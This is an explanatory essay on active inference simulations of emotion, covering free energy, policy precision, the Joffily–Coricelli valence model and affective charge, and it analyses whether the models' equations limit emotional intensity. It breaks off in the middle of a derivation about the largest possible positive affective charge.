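# Active inference simulations of emotion and what their parameters imply about intensity

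## How an active inference agent works and what "intensity" could mean in one

Active inference is a theory of how an agent, whether an animal or a computer program, perceives its surroundings and decides what to do. The agent has a model of the world, and it perceives and acts in ways that keep free energy low. Free energy measures how badly the model fits what the agent observes. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed the theory to explain the brain, and since 2013 researchers have also used it to simulate emotion. They program a small agent, give it a maze or a search task, and interpret some of its internal quantities as emotion, such as how fast free energy falls or how much the agent's confidence in its plans has just changed.

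Much of this work concerns which emotion an agent is in, or whether the emotion is pleasant, rather than how strong it could get. But every model contains at least one quantity that might represent that strength, and because the models are explicit, anyone can check whether the equations limit that quantity and what would raise it.

One reason to ask what intensity could mean in an active inference agent is that minds running on computers might have a wider range of pleasure and suffering than humans, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal or mating matters nearly as much per second, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer would not be under this constraint and could build a mind whose pleasures are as strong as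 the worst torments. Shulman and Bostrom add that bliss or misery entirely outside human experience "might also be possible", though they call the whole idea more speculative than the rest of their case. Their argument gives no scale for measuring a feeling, whereas active inference simulations are among the few places where a theory of feeling comes with explicit numbers. The equations do not settle whether a simulated agent feels anything at all.

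### Hidden states, observations and beliefs

A common teaching example is the T-maze, which van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024) work through in full in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*. The agent starts at the centre. One arm, left or right, holds a reward and the other a loss. A fourth location holds a cue that points to the rewarded arm.

The side the reward is on is a hidden state, meaning that it matters but the agent cannot observe it directly. The agent receives observations, which here are its own location, the cue, and whether it has just met a reward, a loss or nothing. From these it works out a belief, which in this literature means a probability for each possible hidden state. Before seeing the cue, the agent assigns equal probability to left and right. At the cue location it sees the cue point right and becomes certain that the reward is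 on the right, because in its model the cue is perfectly reliable.

An agent of this kind consists of little more than a handful of probability tables, which modellers throughout the field label with the same letters. *Simulating Emotions* (2019) lists them in its primer. A gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. B describes how states change from one moment to the next, partly under the agent's control. C holds the agent's preferences, D its initial beliefs, and E its habits.

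### Free energy

Free energy compares the agent's current belief with the observation that has just arrived. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write it as

F = D_KL[ Q(s) ‖ P(s|o) ] − ln P(o)

Here Q(s) is the agent's belief about the hidden state s, and P(s|o) is the belief it would hold after observation o if it applied probability theory exactly. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The last term, −ln P(o), is called surprise, and it is large when the observation is improbable under the model. Because the logarithms are natural, the result is in nats.

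Suppose the cue is correct nine times in ten, and an agent that starts at even odds sees it point right. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of that cue (0.5 × 0.9 for right, 0.5 × 0.1 for left) and rescales, which gives 0.9 for right. The cue had a probability of one half, so the surprise is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the agent ignored the cue and kept its even odds, its free energy would also include a divergence of 0.51, for a total of 1.20. Moving the belief to 0.9 removes the divergence and lowers the free energy to 0.69, and this reduction is what the theory means by perception.

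No change of belief can take the free energy, F, below the surprise. In a maze with eight hidden states, one could compute the surprise directly. In a large model, the sum over every possible hidden state becomes unmanageable, so F serves as a computable upper bound on the surprise.

### Policies, preferences and expected free energy

Free energy scores what has already happened, so to choose what to do next the agent needs a score for outcomes it has not yet seen. It gives this score to each policy, which is a sequence of actions such as "go to the cue, then to the left arm". With four possible moves and two steps to plan, the T-maze agent has sixteen policies. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn to maximise a reward signal, "policy" instead means a rule that maps each situation to an action.

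Preferences take the place of rewards and punishments in active inference. The modeller gives the agent a probability distribution over observations, called C, and the agent acts so that its observations come to resemble C. It seeks outcomes that have a high probability in C and avoids those that have a low one. This treats preferences as expectations, although wanting food and expecting food are different things for a hungry person. *Simulating Emotions* defends the approach on the ground that a creature that did not in some sense expect food, water and shelter would not pursue them and would soon die. Sajid and colleagues infer that how rewarding an outcome is depends on the agent that observes it and need not be a feature of the environment.

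Expected free energy, G, combines the preferences with the value of finding things out:

G(policy) = − expected information gain − expected log preference

Information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden states to shift after new observations. The log preference is the logarithm of the probability that C assigns to an outcome. The agent favours plans with low G, which are those it expects to be informative or to lead to outcomes it prefers. An equivalent standard form splits G into risk and ambiguity. Risk is the distance between predicted and preferred outcomes, and ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state.

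In the T-maze of van Oostrum and colleagues, a reward has a preference score of 3, no reward a score of 2 and a loss a score of 1. Treating these scores as log preferences reproduces their published policy table almost exactly. On that reading, an arm chosen before seeing the cue is equally likely to give 3 or 1, which averages 2, the same as no reward. Until the agent sees the cue, then, its preferences don't favour any policy, and the policies differ only in how much information they are expected to provide. The agent learns nothing about the reward by waiting in the centre, and the policy of waiting there for both steps has a probability of 2.2%. Going to the cue and staying there has a probability of 9.1%, the highest of the sixteen policies. The four policies that begin with the cue total about 30%, compared with 27% for each arm and 15% for the centre.

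A plan to stay at the cue after reading it gets a good score because the usual simplification evaluates each future step separately and therefore counts the cue's information twice. This does little harm in practice, because the agent carries out only the first action and then plans again. Once it has read the cue, the information term drops to zero and its preferences determine the next move, which is most probably to the rewarded arm. But the double counting could matter when a modeller infers an emotion from G, since part of G's value may come from the method of calculation.

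### The softmax function and policy precision

A step is missing between the scores and those percentages. The softmax function turns any list of scores into probabilities that add up to one. For policies it takes the exponential of minus G for each policy and divides by the total over all policies, so that a lower G means a higher probability. Most versions of active inference first multiply G by a positive number, the policy precision, written with the Greek letter gamma (γ):

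P(policy) = exp(−γG) / (sum of exp(−γG) over all policies)

If one policy has G = 1 and another has G = 3, then at precision 1 the two exponentials are e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻³ = 0.050, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The table shows how these probabilities change when precision halves or doubles while G stays fixed. Beta (β) is the inverse of precision. The last column gives the entropy of the choice, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. For two options, entropy ranges from zero, when one option is certain, to ln 2 (0.69 nats), when both are equally likely.

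| Precision (γ) | Beta (β) | Policy with G = 1 | Policy with G = 3 | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The agent rates the two policies the same way in every row, but how strongly those ratings influence its choice varies. At precision zero it would choose at random, however poorly it rated the worse policy. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) describes gamma as an inverse temperature. In physics, particles move more randomly at higher temperatures, and a higher beta likewise makes the agent's choices more random. Sajid and colleagues accordingly call beta the temperature.

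Precision amplifies only existing differences in G between policies. In the T-maze, where van Oostrum and colleagues use no precision term (equivalent to setting it to 1), the policies have similar G values. Quadrupling the precision there would raise the chance of going to the cue first from 30% to about 41%. For the two policies in the table, the same change would raise the chance of choosing the better one from 88% to 99.97%.

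Many models let the agent estimate its own precision. The agent starts with a prior belief about gamma, usually a gamma distribution (a standard distribution over positive numbers, with no upper limit), and revises the estimate as evidence comes in. *Simulating Emotions* links these revisions to short bursts of dopamine, proposing that a burst occurs when a new observation changes the expected free energy of the agent's policies. Affective charge, which one family of emotion models is based on, is the negative of such a revision to beta.

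### Valence, arousal and intensity

Psychologists distinguish three properties of emotion that people tend to merge in everyday speech. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Arousal is how activated or alert someone is, from drowsy to frantic. Intensity is how strong the emotion is.

Intensity and arousal are the easiest to mix up because many strong emotions, such as terror and rage, also come with agitation and a racing heart. But deep grief can leave a person barely able to move, and few would call it weak. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* defines intensity as the strength or magnitude of the emotional experience, treats arousal as physiological activation, and notes that an intense emotion can be high or low in arousal.

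Ratings of faces show that intensity and arousal can differ. In *Development of the Korean Facial Emotion Stimuli*, happy expressions had the highest mean intensity, 6.18, but their mean arousal was 4.21, below fear at 4.73 and anger at 4.53. These are ratings of expressions, and they may have little to do with what the person in the picture felt. Neutral faces scored 5.67 for intensity, above sad ones at 5.27. If intensity meant strength of feeling, neutral faces should have scored lowest, so the raters may have been judging how clearly each face showed its category.

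A variable that represents arousal well in a simulation doesn't necessarily represent intensity well. Some models, however, define intensity partly by arousal. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024), for example, computes intensity from valence and arousal together, so the more aroused of two equally pleasant states always counts as more intense.

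### Four tests for a measure of intensity

An active inference agent has many quantities that rise and fall, and any of them could be called "intensity", so it helps to set requirements for the term before looking at particular models.

A measure of emotional intensity should come in degrees and reach zero when there is no emotion, or at least when the thing it tracks is absent. The Celsius scale lacks this kind of zero. Its zero marks the freezing point of water rather than an absence of heat, so ten degrees is not twice as warm as five. The size of a change in confidence easily meets the requirement, since zero means no change. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain, though it takes a further argument to show that certainty is a lack of feeling. G meets this requirement poorly, because nothing special happens to an agent whose best policy scores exactly zero.

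A measure of intensity should also stay the same when someone only changes the model's units. Sajid and colleagues point out that log preferences are fixed only up to an additive constant. Adding 100 to both scores in the two-policy example makes them 101 and 103, but the difference between them is still 2 and the probabilities are still 0.88 and 0.12. The level of G has changed while the agent behaves exactly as before, so the level cannot be what makes an emotion strong.

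Requiring preferences to be probabilities that add up to one fixes the constant, but the values then depend on another arbitrary choice, how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. Suppose the modeller adds a wall colour to the T-maze that is red or blue equally often and doesn't matter to the agent. Each outcome splits into two, each with a log preference 0.69 lower than the original's. This doesn't mean that the agent cares less about its reward. The gap between the log preferences for reward and loss is still 2, so a measure based on that gap is unaffected.

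Precision has a similar weakness. Doubling every G and halving gamma leaves the agent's choices unchanged, because only their product enters the softmax. A gamma of 5 in one model and 0.5 in another may therefore describe equally decisive agents. To interpret gamma as a strength, one has to state the scale of G, including the base of the logarithm, since the same G is 1.44 times larger in bits than in nats.

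A number could meet these two mathematical requirements without having anything to do with emotion, so a measure of intensity should also rise and fall with how strongly people say they feel. Simulated agents cannot test this, because the modeller decides what their numbers mean. The natural test is to fit the model to a person's behaviour in a task, calculate the candidate quantity moment by moment, and compare it with the person's own ratings of how strong their feelings are. Ratings of pleasantness alone, of arousal, or of other people's faces would not settle the question. Self-report has well-known faults, but it is the closest thing available to a direct measurement, and there would be little reason to call a quantity "intensity" if it ignored those reports.

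The hardest requirement is that the measure should allow comparison between agents. Shulman and Bostrom explain the difficulty for preferences. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of utility, adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, changes none of the agent's choices. The strength of a preference therefore has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Saying that one agent wants something more than another does requires extra structure that puts both on a common scale.

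Active inference does supply a little of that structure. Log preferences and information gain are both measured in nats and trade off against each other in G. Doubling every log preference while holding precision fixed therefore makes the agent give up more information for a reward and explore less. The size of its preferences thus affects its behaviour, unlike the size of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

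Using the same unit for different agents does not make their feelings comparable, however. The entropy of an agent's choice can reach 0.69 nats if it has two policies and 4.61 if it has a hundred. If entropy measured the strength of some emotion, it is unclear whether the larger agent could feel that emotion more than six times as strongly. Dividing each agent's entropy by its maximum would put both on a scale from 0 to 1, but only by assuming that their strongest possible feelings are equal, and whether digital minds could exceed the human range is the question in dispute. Shulman and Bostrom raise a related objection to methods that give all agents' preferences equal weight, since a digital thermostat might then count as much as a psychologically complex mind.

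### Where a ceiling comes from

A quantity in a simulation may never exceed some value for any of several reasons, and these have very different implications for how high it could go in another agent of the same type.

Some upper limits follow from the form of an equation. A probability cannot exceed 1, and the entropy of a choice among N options cannot exceed ln N, regardless of the agent's behaviour or environment. To remove such a limit, a modeller would have to write a different equation, which would in effect propose a different theory of the emotion.

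Other ceilings are limits by setting, which follow from a number the modeller chose. The entropy example contains both kinds of limit, because the ceiling of ln N comes from the form of entropy, but the modeller chooses N, the number of policies. The T-maze agent has sixteen policies, so its ceiling is 2.77 nats, and its entropy is already close to that on its first move, at about 2.7. With three moves instead of two, it would have sixty-four policies and a ceiling of 4.16 nats. A finding that the model limits intensity means much less when a one-line edit can raise the limit by half.

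Settings can be easy to miss because many are defaults in the code. Sajid and colleagues' scheme stops evaluating a policy once it falls too far behind the most plausible one, with a default threshold of 20, and updates beliefs with a default step size of 4. Nobody chose these values with emotion in mind, but they could still affect any emotional signal that a modeller derives from the policies or from the speed of updating.

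Policy precision has no mathematical upper limit, but its effect on behaviour does. With the gap of 2 in the example, a precision of 2 already gives the better policy a probability of 98%. At a precision of 10, the worse policy has a probability of about two in a billion, and raising precision to 1,000 would make no observable difference. Intensity therefore has a limit if it is defined by behaviour, but not if it is defined by precision. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar question about felt experience. In a footnote, they doubt that a state which captures a mind's whole attention and overrides every other concern is the greatest intensity possible in principle, because a larger mind might contain a greater amount of such maximally intense experience. The softmax is not evidence for or against their view, but it shows that an agent can be in effect totally committed to a plan while an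 internal quantity could still grow without limit.

Finally, a quantity may stay low only because nothing in the environment pushed it higher. Surprise, for example, has no upper limit by form. An outcome to which the model gave one chance in a hundred yields 4.6 nats, and one chance in a million yields 13.8. In the T-maze, the agent's model gives a 98% chance of the reward in the correct arm, so an agent that is sure of the side and still fails to find the reward has a surprise of 3.9 nats. That figure is a limit by setting, and changing the 98% to 99.9% would raise it to 6.9. But if the cue always points the right way and the reward is always there, the agent's surprise on entering the arm is 0.02 nats in every run, and a graph of the simulation would make the agent look very placid. If the cue pointed the wrong way one time in ten, surprise would reach 3.9 nats in some runs, with no change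 to the agent.

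## Valence as the speed at which free energy falls

The earliest of these models comes from Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*. They define valence as the speed at which free energy falls:

valence(t) = −F′(t)

F′(t), the first time derivative of free energy, is how fast free energy changes at time t. A state is pleasant while free energy falls, unpleasant while it rises and neutral while it stays constant. In a simulation that runs in separate trials, valence is the previous trial's free energy minus the current trial's, so an agent whose free energy drops from 3 nats to 1 has a valence of +2.

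Valence depends on how fast free energy changes, not on its level, so an agent whose free energy stays at 50 nats has the same neutral valence as one whose free energy stays at 0.1. Joffily and Coricelli give the example of a magic trick, which surprises people by seeming to break the laws of physics and pleases them most when they understand it. This view of valence is older than active inference. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) notes that Carver and Scheier proposed in 1990 that feelings reflect how fast a person is moving towards or away from a goal.

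Defining valence as a rate also fits the way feelings fade with repetition. *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements* (2026), which cites the 2013 definition, describes work by Ueda and colleagues in which repeated exposure to the same stimulus gradually weakened emotional responses. Once an agent's model predicts the stimulus well, its free energy can fall only a little further.

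### Hope, fear and the second derivative

The sign of F′ separates pleasant from unpleasant states but cannot tell hope from happiness. For this Joffily and Coricelli add the second derivative, F″, which is the acceleration of free energy. They assign an emotion to each combination of signs:

| Emotion | What free energy is doing | F′ | F″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | Falling faster and faster | Negative | Negative |
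| Happiness | Falling more and more slowly | Negative | Positive |
| Fear | Rising faster and faster | Positive | Positive |
| Unhappiness | Rising more and more slowly | Positive | Negative |
| Relief | Starting to fall after a rise | Just below zero | Negative |
| Disappointment | Starting to rise after a fall | Just above zero | Positive |
| Surprise (neutral) | Constant, at any level | Zero | Zero |

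On this account, an agent hopes when free energy falls faster and faster, because the acceleration points to still lower free energy ahead. When the fall slows, most of the improvement has already happened, and the agent is happy with where it is. An agent can move from a negative emotion to a positive one only through relief, and from a positive emotion to a negative one only through disappointment. The table has no entry for free energy that falls at a constant rate, a state that is pleasant by definition but is neither hope nor happiness.

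Psychologists and philosophers have usually distinguished emotions such as happiness and hope by how certain the person is. Someone waiting for a train is happy if she is sure it is on time, and hopeful if she wants it to be on time but doesn't know. Joffily and Coricelli leave certainty out of their definitions and use their simulation to test whether the emotions still differ in certainty.

### How valence changes the learning rate

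In this model valence also affects how much the agent relies on what it has already learned. Rising free energy suggests that the world has changed, so the agent should give more weight to recent observations. Falling free energy suggests that the agent's model still works and that it can learn more slowly.

The agent does this by adjusting its variance, a measure of how uncertain it is about its current estimate. New evidence moves an uncertain estimate further, so a higher variance means faster learning. The rule is

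ln(adjusted variance) = ln(variance) + λF′ − τ

where λ (lambda) is the agent's sensitivity to its own valence and τ (tau) is its mood. With λ at 0.8, a rise of 1 nat multiplies the variance by 2.2, and a fall of 1 nat multiplies it by 0.45. Mood works constantly, whatever the agent observes. A mood of −0.13 raises the variance by 14% on every trial, which keeps the agent a little doubtful of its own estimates. (The summary of this model by Pattisapu and colleagues has the effect the wrong way round, with positive valence speeding up learning.)

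Joffily and Coricelli suggest that very low values of τ could describe depression and very high values could describe mania. They predict that people at either extreme would be worse at tracking a changing environment than people in between.

### The slot machine simulation

The simulated task is to estimate how often a slot machine pays out. On each of 320 trials, the machine gives either $1 or $0. For the first 100 trials, the chance of $1 is 50%. For the next 120 trials, it switches between 90% and 10% every 20 trials. The last 100 trials repeat the outcomes of the first 100 in the same order.

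Joffily and Coricelli gave these outcomes to two agents. One uses a model by Mathys and colleagues to explicitly estimate volatility, or how quickly the machine's odds are changing. The other assumes that the odds never change and has only valence and mood to correct it. The volatility agent needs three hidden states and three parameters, and the valence agent needs two of each.

With λ and τ both at zero, the valence agent settled on an estimate of 50% and stayed there, even while the true chance jumped between 90% and 10%. This happened because, under the update equations, the variance starts at 1 and shrinks with every trial. After the first hundred trials it is about 0.04, and a single outcome moves an estimate of 50% by only half a percentage point.

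A mood of −0.13 alone made the agent follow the changes much as the volatility agent did. At even odds, this mood keeps the variance above about 0.49, so one outcome moves the estimate by about six points. When Joffily and Coricelli also set λ to 0.8, the estimate moved faster and came closer to the true odds. The variance rose after negative valence, fell after positive valence, and returned to a stable baseline in the last hundred trials. The volatility agent was less steady in those trials than in the first hundred, although the outcomes were identical.

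These results show that a valence signal can partly replace an explicit estimate of volatility. The comparison relies on plots and includes no accuracy score, so it doesn't establish how well the signal does this. Some of the success also comes from mood, a constant the modellers chose, and Joffily and Coricelli note that good tracking requires a suitable negative value for it.

Across 100 runs of the task with fresh outcomes and λ at 0.4, the average variance in the stable stages was 0.68 after the onset of hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness. In the volatile stage, the averages were 1.07 and 0.69. Hope and fear therefore went with greater uncertainty, as the traditional theories hold, even though they were not defined that way.

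The simulated agent has no preference for winning money, which is odd for a model of emotion. If an agent expects $1 with a probability of 90% and has a variance of 0.5, its free energy is about 0.1 nats when it gets $1 and 2.1 nats when it gets $0, so a loss straight after a win has a valence of about −2. Because the equations treat the two outcomes symmetrically, an agent that was equally sure of getting nothing would have the same valence on winning a dollar.

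Joffily and Coricelli accept that a violated expectation always has negative valence. They explain pleasant surprises by giving each level of an agent's model its own free energy, and so its own valence. When an old friend who lives far away appears at the door, the visit violates expectations about where the friend is, which is unpleasant at that level. It also fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones, which is pleasant at a higher level. This explanation may work for people, but the slot machine agent has no level that represents wanting to win.

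### The peak has no limit, but the net total does

The natural candidate for a measure of intensity here is the size of F′, in nats per second or nats per trial. Joffily and Coricelli use the word this way when they describe positive and negative valences as more intense in the volatile stage.

The speed at which free energy falls does well on the mathematical requirements for a measure of intensity. It has a meaningful zero, which occurs when free energy stops changing. It also stays the same when a constant is added to free energy, such as the extra surprise that a random wall colour would add to every observation in the T-maze.

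Adding up valence over time gives a simple result. Since valence is the rate at which free energy falls, its sum from the start of a period to the end is

total valence = F(start) − F(end)

Free energy can never be lower than surprise, so F(end) has a lower bound. An agent that starts at 12 nats and cannot get below 2 can have a net total valence of at most +10, however long it runs and however well it learns. Joffily and Coricelli don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their definition.

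The definition puts no such limit on valence at a single moment. Suppose two agents each lose 10 nats of free energy at a steady rate, one over 10 seconds and the other over 1 second. Their valences are 1 and 10 nats per second, but valence added up over time is 10 nats for both. If the second agent took a hundredth of a second, its valence would be 1,000 nats per second and its total would still be 10 nats. If intensity means how strong a feeling is at a given moment, then this model puts no ceiling on it. The model does limit intensity multiplied by duration, so the strongest pleasures must also be the shortest.

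The limit on the total applies only to net valence, which is positive valence minus negative. An agent whose free energy rises by 5 nats and falls by 5, ten times over, has 50 nats of positive valence and 50 of negative. By repeating this cycle, it could accumulate any amount of pleasure, provided that it also went through an equal amount of displeasure. An agent's net gain is limited by how badly its model fits at the start, but its net loss has no limit because free energy can rise without bound.

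The form of the definition prevents the net total of valence from exceeding the available drop in free energy, but the size of that drop depends on the model's settings. A modeller could increase it by giving the agent worse initial beliefs, which leads to the strange conclusion that the agents that start out most mistaken have the most pleasure ahead of them. An agent that already predicted its world as well as possible could never have a positive net total.

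In the slot machine task, even peak valence is limited because time is counted in whole trials. Free energy cannot fall below zero when there are only two possible outcomes, so positive valence on one trial is at most the free energy of the previous trial. A later driving model divides the change in free energy by the length of the time step, which changes the scale again.

Some theorists would also set zero valence at the rate of change the agent expects. *Mastering uncertainty*, an account of why people enjoy video games, treats valence as positive when an agent reduces its errors faster than it expected to, and negative when it reduces them more slowly. If both agents in the example expected to lose 1 nat per second, the slow one would have a valence of 0 and the fast one +9. Total valence would also no longer be limited, because an agent that expected its free energy to rise by half a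 nat per second, but kept it level, would gain half a nat of valence every second for as long as that expectation lasted.

The size of F′ still has two problems as a measure of an emotion's strength. First, unchanging agony would count as neutral, because a high but constant free energy has a derivative of zero. Joffily and Coricelli do allow for lasting bad states through mood, but the modeller chooses τ independently of free energy. Second, an agent with several levels has several valences at once, and the model has no rule for combining them. Adding them would make a level at +3 and another at −3 cancel out to no feeling, while adding their absolute values would let a modeller increase intensity by building in more levels.

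Experiments are needed to find out whether people's feelings follow F′ at all. Joffily and Coricelli propose comparing the valence from a fitted model with people's own reports, but their study has no human participants.

### Objections about action and arousal

Hesp and colleagues, who later based a model of emotion on affective charge, object that Joffily and Coricelli's 2013 account has no formal link to action. The 2013 paper does contain a partial answer. It defines free energy as complexity minus accuracy, where complexity is how far the agent's beliefs have moved from its prior beliefs, and accuracy is how well those beliefs predict its observations. Actions change what the agent observes, so they can improve accuracy. Someone who expects to be warm and walks over to a heater lowers their free energy, so the walk has positive valence.

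Actions can produce valence in this model, but valence changes only the variance and has no direct effect on what the agent does. The two slot machine agents don't choose anything, and the model contains no policies for them to compare, so we can't test the strength of a feeling in these agents by how much it would make them give up or how hard they would work to end it.

Ransom et al. (2020) find a similar gap in explaining attention. Things that people associate with reward or punishment catch their attention even when people don't expect those things to provide reliable information. Ransom et al. argue that the rate of change of free energy doesn't explain this.

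Pattisapu and colleagues object that Joffily and Coricelli merge valence with arousal by distinguishing all their emotions using free energy and its derivatives, without a separate measure of activation. The criticism is fair when applied to the table, because F″ is the only quantity there besides valence, and Joffily and Coricelli say it is unclear what F″ corresponds to in psychology.

The level of free energy could still represent another part of emotion, since it can be high or low in a neutral state. *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential* (2020) treats the free energy that remains after perception as the potential for arousal. Combining this with the account of valence would let an agent be highly aroused without feeling good or bad. It would also reopen the question of which quantity is intensity, because some researchers use "intensity" to mean arousal, as *Modeling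 the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* does.

The variance could also stand for arousal. It resembles the entropy of the agent's beliefs, the measure that Pattisapu and colleagues prefer. But in the 2013 model, valence itself raises or lowers the variance. The faster free energy falls, the more the rule reduces the agent's uncertainty. If uncertainty stood for arousal, intense pleasure would therefore always be calming, and the model would have trouble representing elation.

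## Affective charge: emotion as a change in confidence about one's plans

In Joffily and Coricelli's model, valence changes how fast an agent learns but has no direct effect on what it does. Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, connect valence to action by basing it on how much an agent trusts its action model, the part of its model that evaluates plans. They call this trust "subjective fitness" and represent it by policy precision. Affective charge (AC) is the change in this trust when new evidence arrives. A positive charge makes the agent commit more firmly to the policies with the lowest G, while a negative charge makes its choices more random.

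The model has two levels. The lower level, which produces affective charge, is an ordinary active inference agent that estimates its own precision. The upper level uses the charge to infer whether the agent is in a "positive" or a "negative" valence state, and that state influences the lower level's starting precision. The maximum size of a single charge depends on the lower level's equations.

### How the agent updates its confidence

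The agent begins with a prior belief about its precision, a gamma distribution with a mean of 1/β. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* (Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues, 2026), which models how monkeys plan sequences of movements, uses the same kind of prior, Γ(1, β). When β is 1, this prior gives a probability of about 5% that precision exceeds 3, and about 1 in 22,000 that it exceeds 10.

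The agent then works out two sets of probabilities for its policies:

prior policy beliefs = softmax(−γG)

posterior policy beliefs = softmax(−γG − F)

The prior beliefs depend only on how good each policy looks in advance. The posterior beliefs also depend on each policy's free energy, F, which is high when the agent's observations would be unexpected under that policy. For example, an agent that finds itself in the left arm of a maze has strong evidence against every policy that would have taken it right.

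Affective charge and the new beta follow from these beliefs:

AC = (prior policy beliefs − posterior policy beliefs) · G

updated β = β − AC

The product equals the average G under the agent's prior beliefs about policies minus the average G under its posterior beliefs, so the charge is positive when evidence shifts the agent towards policies with a lower G. Hesp and colleagues print the opposite sign in some places, but a positive charge raises precision only with the sign used here. Sajid and colleagues give the same update for beta.

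This example uses the same two policies, with G = 1 and G = 3, and starts beta at 1. The table shows the update after an observation that favours the better policy by 1.9 nats, and after a different observation that favours the worse policy by 4.2 nats.

| Evidence | Belief in policy with G = 1 | Belief in policy with G = 3 | Average G | AC | Updated β | Updated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
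| None yet | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.24 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Favours the better policy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.04 | +0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Favours the worse policy | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.80 | −1.56 | 2.56 | 0.39 |

The negative charge is almost eight times the size of the positive one, partly because it came from stronger evidence. But if the first observation had also provided 4.2 nats of evidence, the positive charge would have risen only from +0.20 to +0.23.

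### Fleeing with certainty

An agent can have a negative affective charge and still be sure what to do. Hesp and colleagues give the example of prey that flee with great certainty while their charge is strongly negative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gazelle can graze (G = 1) or flee (G = 5). At a beta of 1, it starts out 98% committed to grazing. Signs of a predator then make it 99.9% committed to fleeing. Its average G rises from 1.07 to 5.00, which gives a charge of −3.92 and cuts its precision to 0.20. The entropy of its posterior policy beliefs is close to zero, so it has almost no doubt about which policy to follow, but it has lost confidence in the model that led it to favor grazing.

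This result depends on the predator changing F, as evidence about policies, while G stays the same. But G also depends on observations, and *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* notes that the agent has to re-evaluate it after each one. The prior over policies therefore changes with new outcomes, which Sajid and colleagues describe as an unusual feature of active inference.

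Suppose the gazelle recalculates G after seeing the predator, and grazing now has G = 9 while fleeing still has G = 5. Its prior beliefs now favour fleeing as well. Any further evidence for fleeing produces a small positive charge, at most +0.07, although its situation has become much worse. Similarly, adding 100 to the G of every policy has no effect on affective charge. This makes the charge independent of the arbitrary constant in log preferences, but it also means that the charge does not reflect a disaster that makes every plan worse by the same amount.

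### A relative of reward prediction error

Affective charge resembles reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it expected. A low G plays a role similar to a high reward, so the fall in average G has much the same form as this error. Reinforcement learning programs learn from reward prediction error, and neuroscientists have linked it to dopamine. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (2024) describes affective charge as this kind of error and cites earlier work that associated the signal with short bursts of dopamine, including *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2014).

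*The phantastic organ* explains that reward and confidence often change together because an unexpected reward can make an agent more confident in its current course of action, and a disappointing outcome can make it less confident. They change separately when information helps the agent choose but brings no reward. If dopamine signals changes in policy precision, meaning the agent's confidence in its plans, such information should also produce a dopamine response. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* argues that an agent needs to estimate how far to trust its evaluation of policies, in addition to knowing what it wants and how to get it.

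Affective charge also differs from reward prediction error when an agent receives an unexpected bonus that would have arrived whatever it did. The reward prediction error is positive, but the bonus fits every policy equally well, so the agent's posterior policy beliefs equal its prior ones and its affective charge is zero. A person might be delighted by such a bonus, which suggests that affective charge captures only some of what makes good news pleasant.

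The formula for affective charge compares two sets of beliefs and contains no rate, so the result is the same whether the agent moves from one set to the other in a second or an hour. An engineer therefore can't increase affective charge just by running the agent faster, although the agent would go through more updates per second. Affective charge is easy to confuse with the speed at which errors fall. *Born to act* describes it as a measure of whether prediction error is shrinking at an accelerating or decelerating rate, which is closer to the second derivative that Joffily and Coricelli use to distinguish hope from happiness.

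### The limit on good news

Hesp and colleagues' equations imply limits on affective charge, though their paper does not derive them. The calculations from here on do so, first for an agent with no habits, meaning no tendency to prefer some policies regardless of their G.

The best possible news makes the agent certain of its lowest-G policy. The charge is then the average G under the prior beliefs minus the lowest G. With two policies, this equals the gap between their G values multiplied by the prior probability of the worse policy. The difficulty is that a wider gap makes this probability smaller, because the agent already expects to follow the better policy. The worst possible news makes the agent certain of the worse policy instead. With beta at 1, a single update allows these charges:

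| Gap in G | Prior belief in the better policy | Largest positive AC | Largest negative AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | +0.19 | −0.31 |
| 1 | 73% | +0.27 | −0.73 |
| 1.28 | 78% | +0.28 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 88% | +0.24 | −1.76 |
| 4 | 98% | +0.07 | −3.93 |
| 10 | 99.995% | +0.0005 | −10.00 |

The largest possible positive charge is 0.28, at a gap of 1.28. Beyond that gap, higher stakes increase the possible displeasure and reduce the possible pleasure.

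The same reasoning works for n policies. Suppose one policy is best and the other n − 1 are all worse than it by the same gap, and let d be that gap divided by beta. If the agent becomes certain of the best policy, its charge is

AC/β = (n − 1)d / (eᵈ + n − 1)

This is largest when (d − 1)eᵈ = n − 1, and at that point AC/β is simply d − 1. Unequal gaps cannot give a higher value, because the formula reaches its maximum only when every worse policy has the same gap. The solution uses the Lambert function W, where W(x) is the number w for which w × eʷ = x:

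largest positive AC = β × W((n − 1)/e)

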